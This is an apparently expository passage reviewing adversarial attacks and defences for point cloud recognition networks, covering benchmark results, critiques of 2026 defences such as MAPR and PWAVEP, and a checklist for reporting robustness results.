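Attack papers use different budgets, networks and defences, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes common settings. The benchmark tests eight networks against 11 untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud. Attacks that shift points may change each coordinate by up to 0.16, so a point can move up to 0.28 in total. Other attacks add 100 points or delete 200.

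In this benchmark, the attacker has no access to the network under test and generates every adversarial cloud using a separately trained PointNet. The attacker and defender don't know each other's methods. The benchmark therefore measures how well attacks transfer, and its results differ greatly from white-box results. Xiang and colleagues' attack succeeds on almost every cloud when it has the gradients of the PointNet under attack, but in this benchmark it lowered an undefended PointNet's accuracy only from 87.64% to 85.58%.

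| Defence | Average accuracy over all networks and attacks | PointNet under PGD | PointNet under SI-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.06% | 34.32% | 31.40% |
| Outlier removal | 75.19% | 42.10% | 63.21% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% | 80.15% | 53.08% |
| Combined defence | 83.45% | 76.70% | 76.26% |

Hybrid training is adversarial training on a mixture of shifted, added and deleted points. The combined defence adds outlier removal and a network that rebuilds the surface. (Another of the paper's tables gives hybrid training 76.26% under SI-Adv, which in the leaderboard is the figure for the combined defence.)

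An average over many attacks can hide how easily a network fails. The undefended networks average 67.06% accuracy under attack, but one of them, PointConv, falls to 9.81% under PGD. A real attacker would choose the most effective attack, so the lowest accuracy matters more than the average. With the combined defence, the lowest accuracy is also good, at least 70% for every network and attack. But none of the attacks was adapted to the defence, so its 83.45% average is little evidence of how accurate the networks would be under an adaptive attack.

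Hybrid training also did much better against an attack included in its training data. Some of the training clouds had been attacked with PGD, and PointNet kept 80.15% accuracy under PGD. Under L3A, a shifting attack absent from the training data, accuracy was only 50.28%.

### Manifold-aligned training in 2026

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, report more recent results for trained networks, including CurveNet and PointMLP, which are newer than DGCNN. Their method, MAPR, gives the network extra information about each point, such as an estimate of the local curvature and averages over nearby points. It also trains the network to give similar answers for a cloud $X$ and a slightly rotated and jittered copy $X'$, using the loss

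$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=\frac{D\big(f(X),f(X')\big)}{\lVert\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\rVert^2+c}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, $\Phi$ stands for the extra features and $c$ is a small constant. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes a lot but the local geometry hardly changes. The jitter is random, so this is not adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that limits how far each coordinate can move. "Adversarial" refers to the adversarial training that Alonso and colleagues used for comparison.

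| Network | ModelNet40: ordinary | Adversarial | MAPR | ScanObjectNN: ordinary | Adversarial | MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.35% | 21.56% | 32.82% | 1.53% | 3.16% | 6.00% |
| PointNet++ | 11.55% | 19.49% | 61.79% | 0.00% | 0.59% | 16.10% |
| DGCNN | 7.50% | 42.63% | 50.20% | 0.52% | 6.21% | 7.18% |
| CurveNet | 63.90% | 75.61% | 69.45% | 14.64% | 27.72% | 26.34% |
| PointMLP | 10.78% | 32.78% | 55.83% | 0.35% | 4.37% | 6.18% |

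MAPR raises accuracy for every network on both datasets, but most of the networks still misclassify more than nine in ten scans of real objects. The gap between FGSM and iterative attacks also remains. On ModelNet40, an ordinary DGCNN had 80.88% accuracy under FGSM and 7.50% under PGD.

These percentages can't be compared with those of Sun and colleagues, because the description of the test attacks gives no budget. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak, because that training used an L2 budget of 0.05, whereas the attack in the table limits each coordinate. If 0.05 was the limit for the whole cloud, each of the 2,048 points could move only 0.0011 when all moved equally, so the networks would have trained against almost no movement.

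CurveNet's 63.90% without a defence is suspiciously high. Li and colleagues also tested an undefended CurveNet on ModelNet40, and four of their five attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. The budgets and settings may differ, but it is likely that PGD works poorly on CurveNet and that the network itself isn't especially robust.

It is unclear whether the attacks on MAPR were adaptive. The extra features depend on the coordinates, so a full attack has to compute gradients through them as well, and Alonso and colleagues don't say in their experimental setup whether theirs did. This matters because the features and the consistency loss worked far better together than separately. On PointNet++, accuracy under PGD was 8.59% with the features alone, 11.47% with the consistency loss alone, and 61.79% with both. The network may have learned to rely on averages over neighbours, which small irregular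 movements hardly affect. But an attack that treated those averages as constants would produce the same pattern, because it would have no gradient for the inputs that mattered most.

### Wavelet purification in 2026

PWAVEP, from February 2026, cleans the cloud instead of retraining the network. It links each point to its neighbours and splits the coordinates into patterns of different frequencies, using wavelets to track where on the object each pattern occurs. It then scores each point based on the classifier's gradient and on how isolated the point is. It treats the 1% of points with the highest scores as beyond repair and deletes them, then removes the most suspicious high-frequency component from each of the next 9%.

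On ModelNet40, undefended PointNet had 0.00% accuracy under SI-Adv and 5.33% under HiT-ADV. PWAVEP purification raised these figures to 75.50% and 66.49%, compared with 63.11% and 59.61% for outlier removal. Across all four networks, accuracy after purification ranged from 66.49% to 89.81%. The paper's summary reports a rise from near 0% to 97%, but results that high occur only on ShapeNet.

Li and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but the attacker knows only the classifier and the dataset. None of their attacks takes the purification into account, so these results correspond to the 84.5% for DUP-Net rather than the 0.0%. An adaptive attack looks feasible because the wavelet filter is linear in the coordinates once the program has chosen which points to filter and delete. An attacker can hold that choice fixed, compute the gradient through the filter and choose again at the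 next step.

PWAVEP also assumes that attackers favour high-frequency changes because they are harder to see. Of the five attacks, HiT-ADV, which deforms the shape more smoothly, left accuracy lowest in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. An attacker who knows about the filter could favour low frequencies, but the change of shape would be more visible.

Another weakness is that many of the clouds SI-Adv produced against PointNet probably sit just beyond the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. Purification hardly restored their original shape, reducing the Chamfer distance to the clean cloud only from 0.000584 to 0.000537, yet three quarters of the labels became correct. Outlier removal nearly tripled the distance and still corrected 63.11% of the labels. Attacks that keep moving points until they have used the whole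 budget would be a harder test, even without knowledge of the defence.

Neither 2026 paper used a network pretrained on a large collection of shapes, so the results don't show whether pretraining helps.

### A checklist for reading or reporting a result

The last column applies the checklist to the 16.1% accuracy under attack that Sun and colleagues report for PointNet with max pooling. Any result under attack should be reported with the accuracy on clean clouds, which is 80.5% for this network.

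| Item | What to find out | The 16.1% result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Does the budget limit each coordinate, each point or the whole cloud? | 0.05 per coordinate |
| Scale | What range do the coordinates have, and how many points are there? | −1 to 1, with 1,024 points |
| Steps | How many steps did the attack take, how long were they, and do more steps change the result? | 200 steps of 0.005 |
| Restarts | Did the attack start at random, and how often did it try again? | Random start, no repeats reported |
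| Loss | Which loss did the attack use, and did the tester try another? | Cross-entropy |
| Constraint | Did the points have to stay on the surface or keep it smooth? | No constraint beyond the budget |
| Defence | Did the attacker know the defence and compute gradients through all of it? | Yes: the defence is adversarial training, and the attack uses the trained network's gradients |
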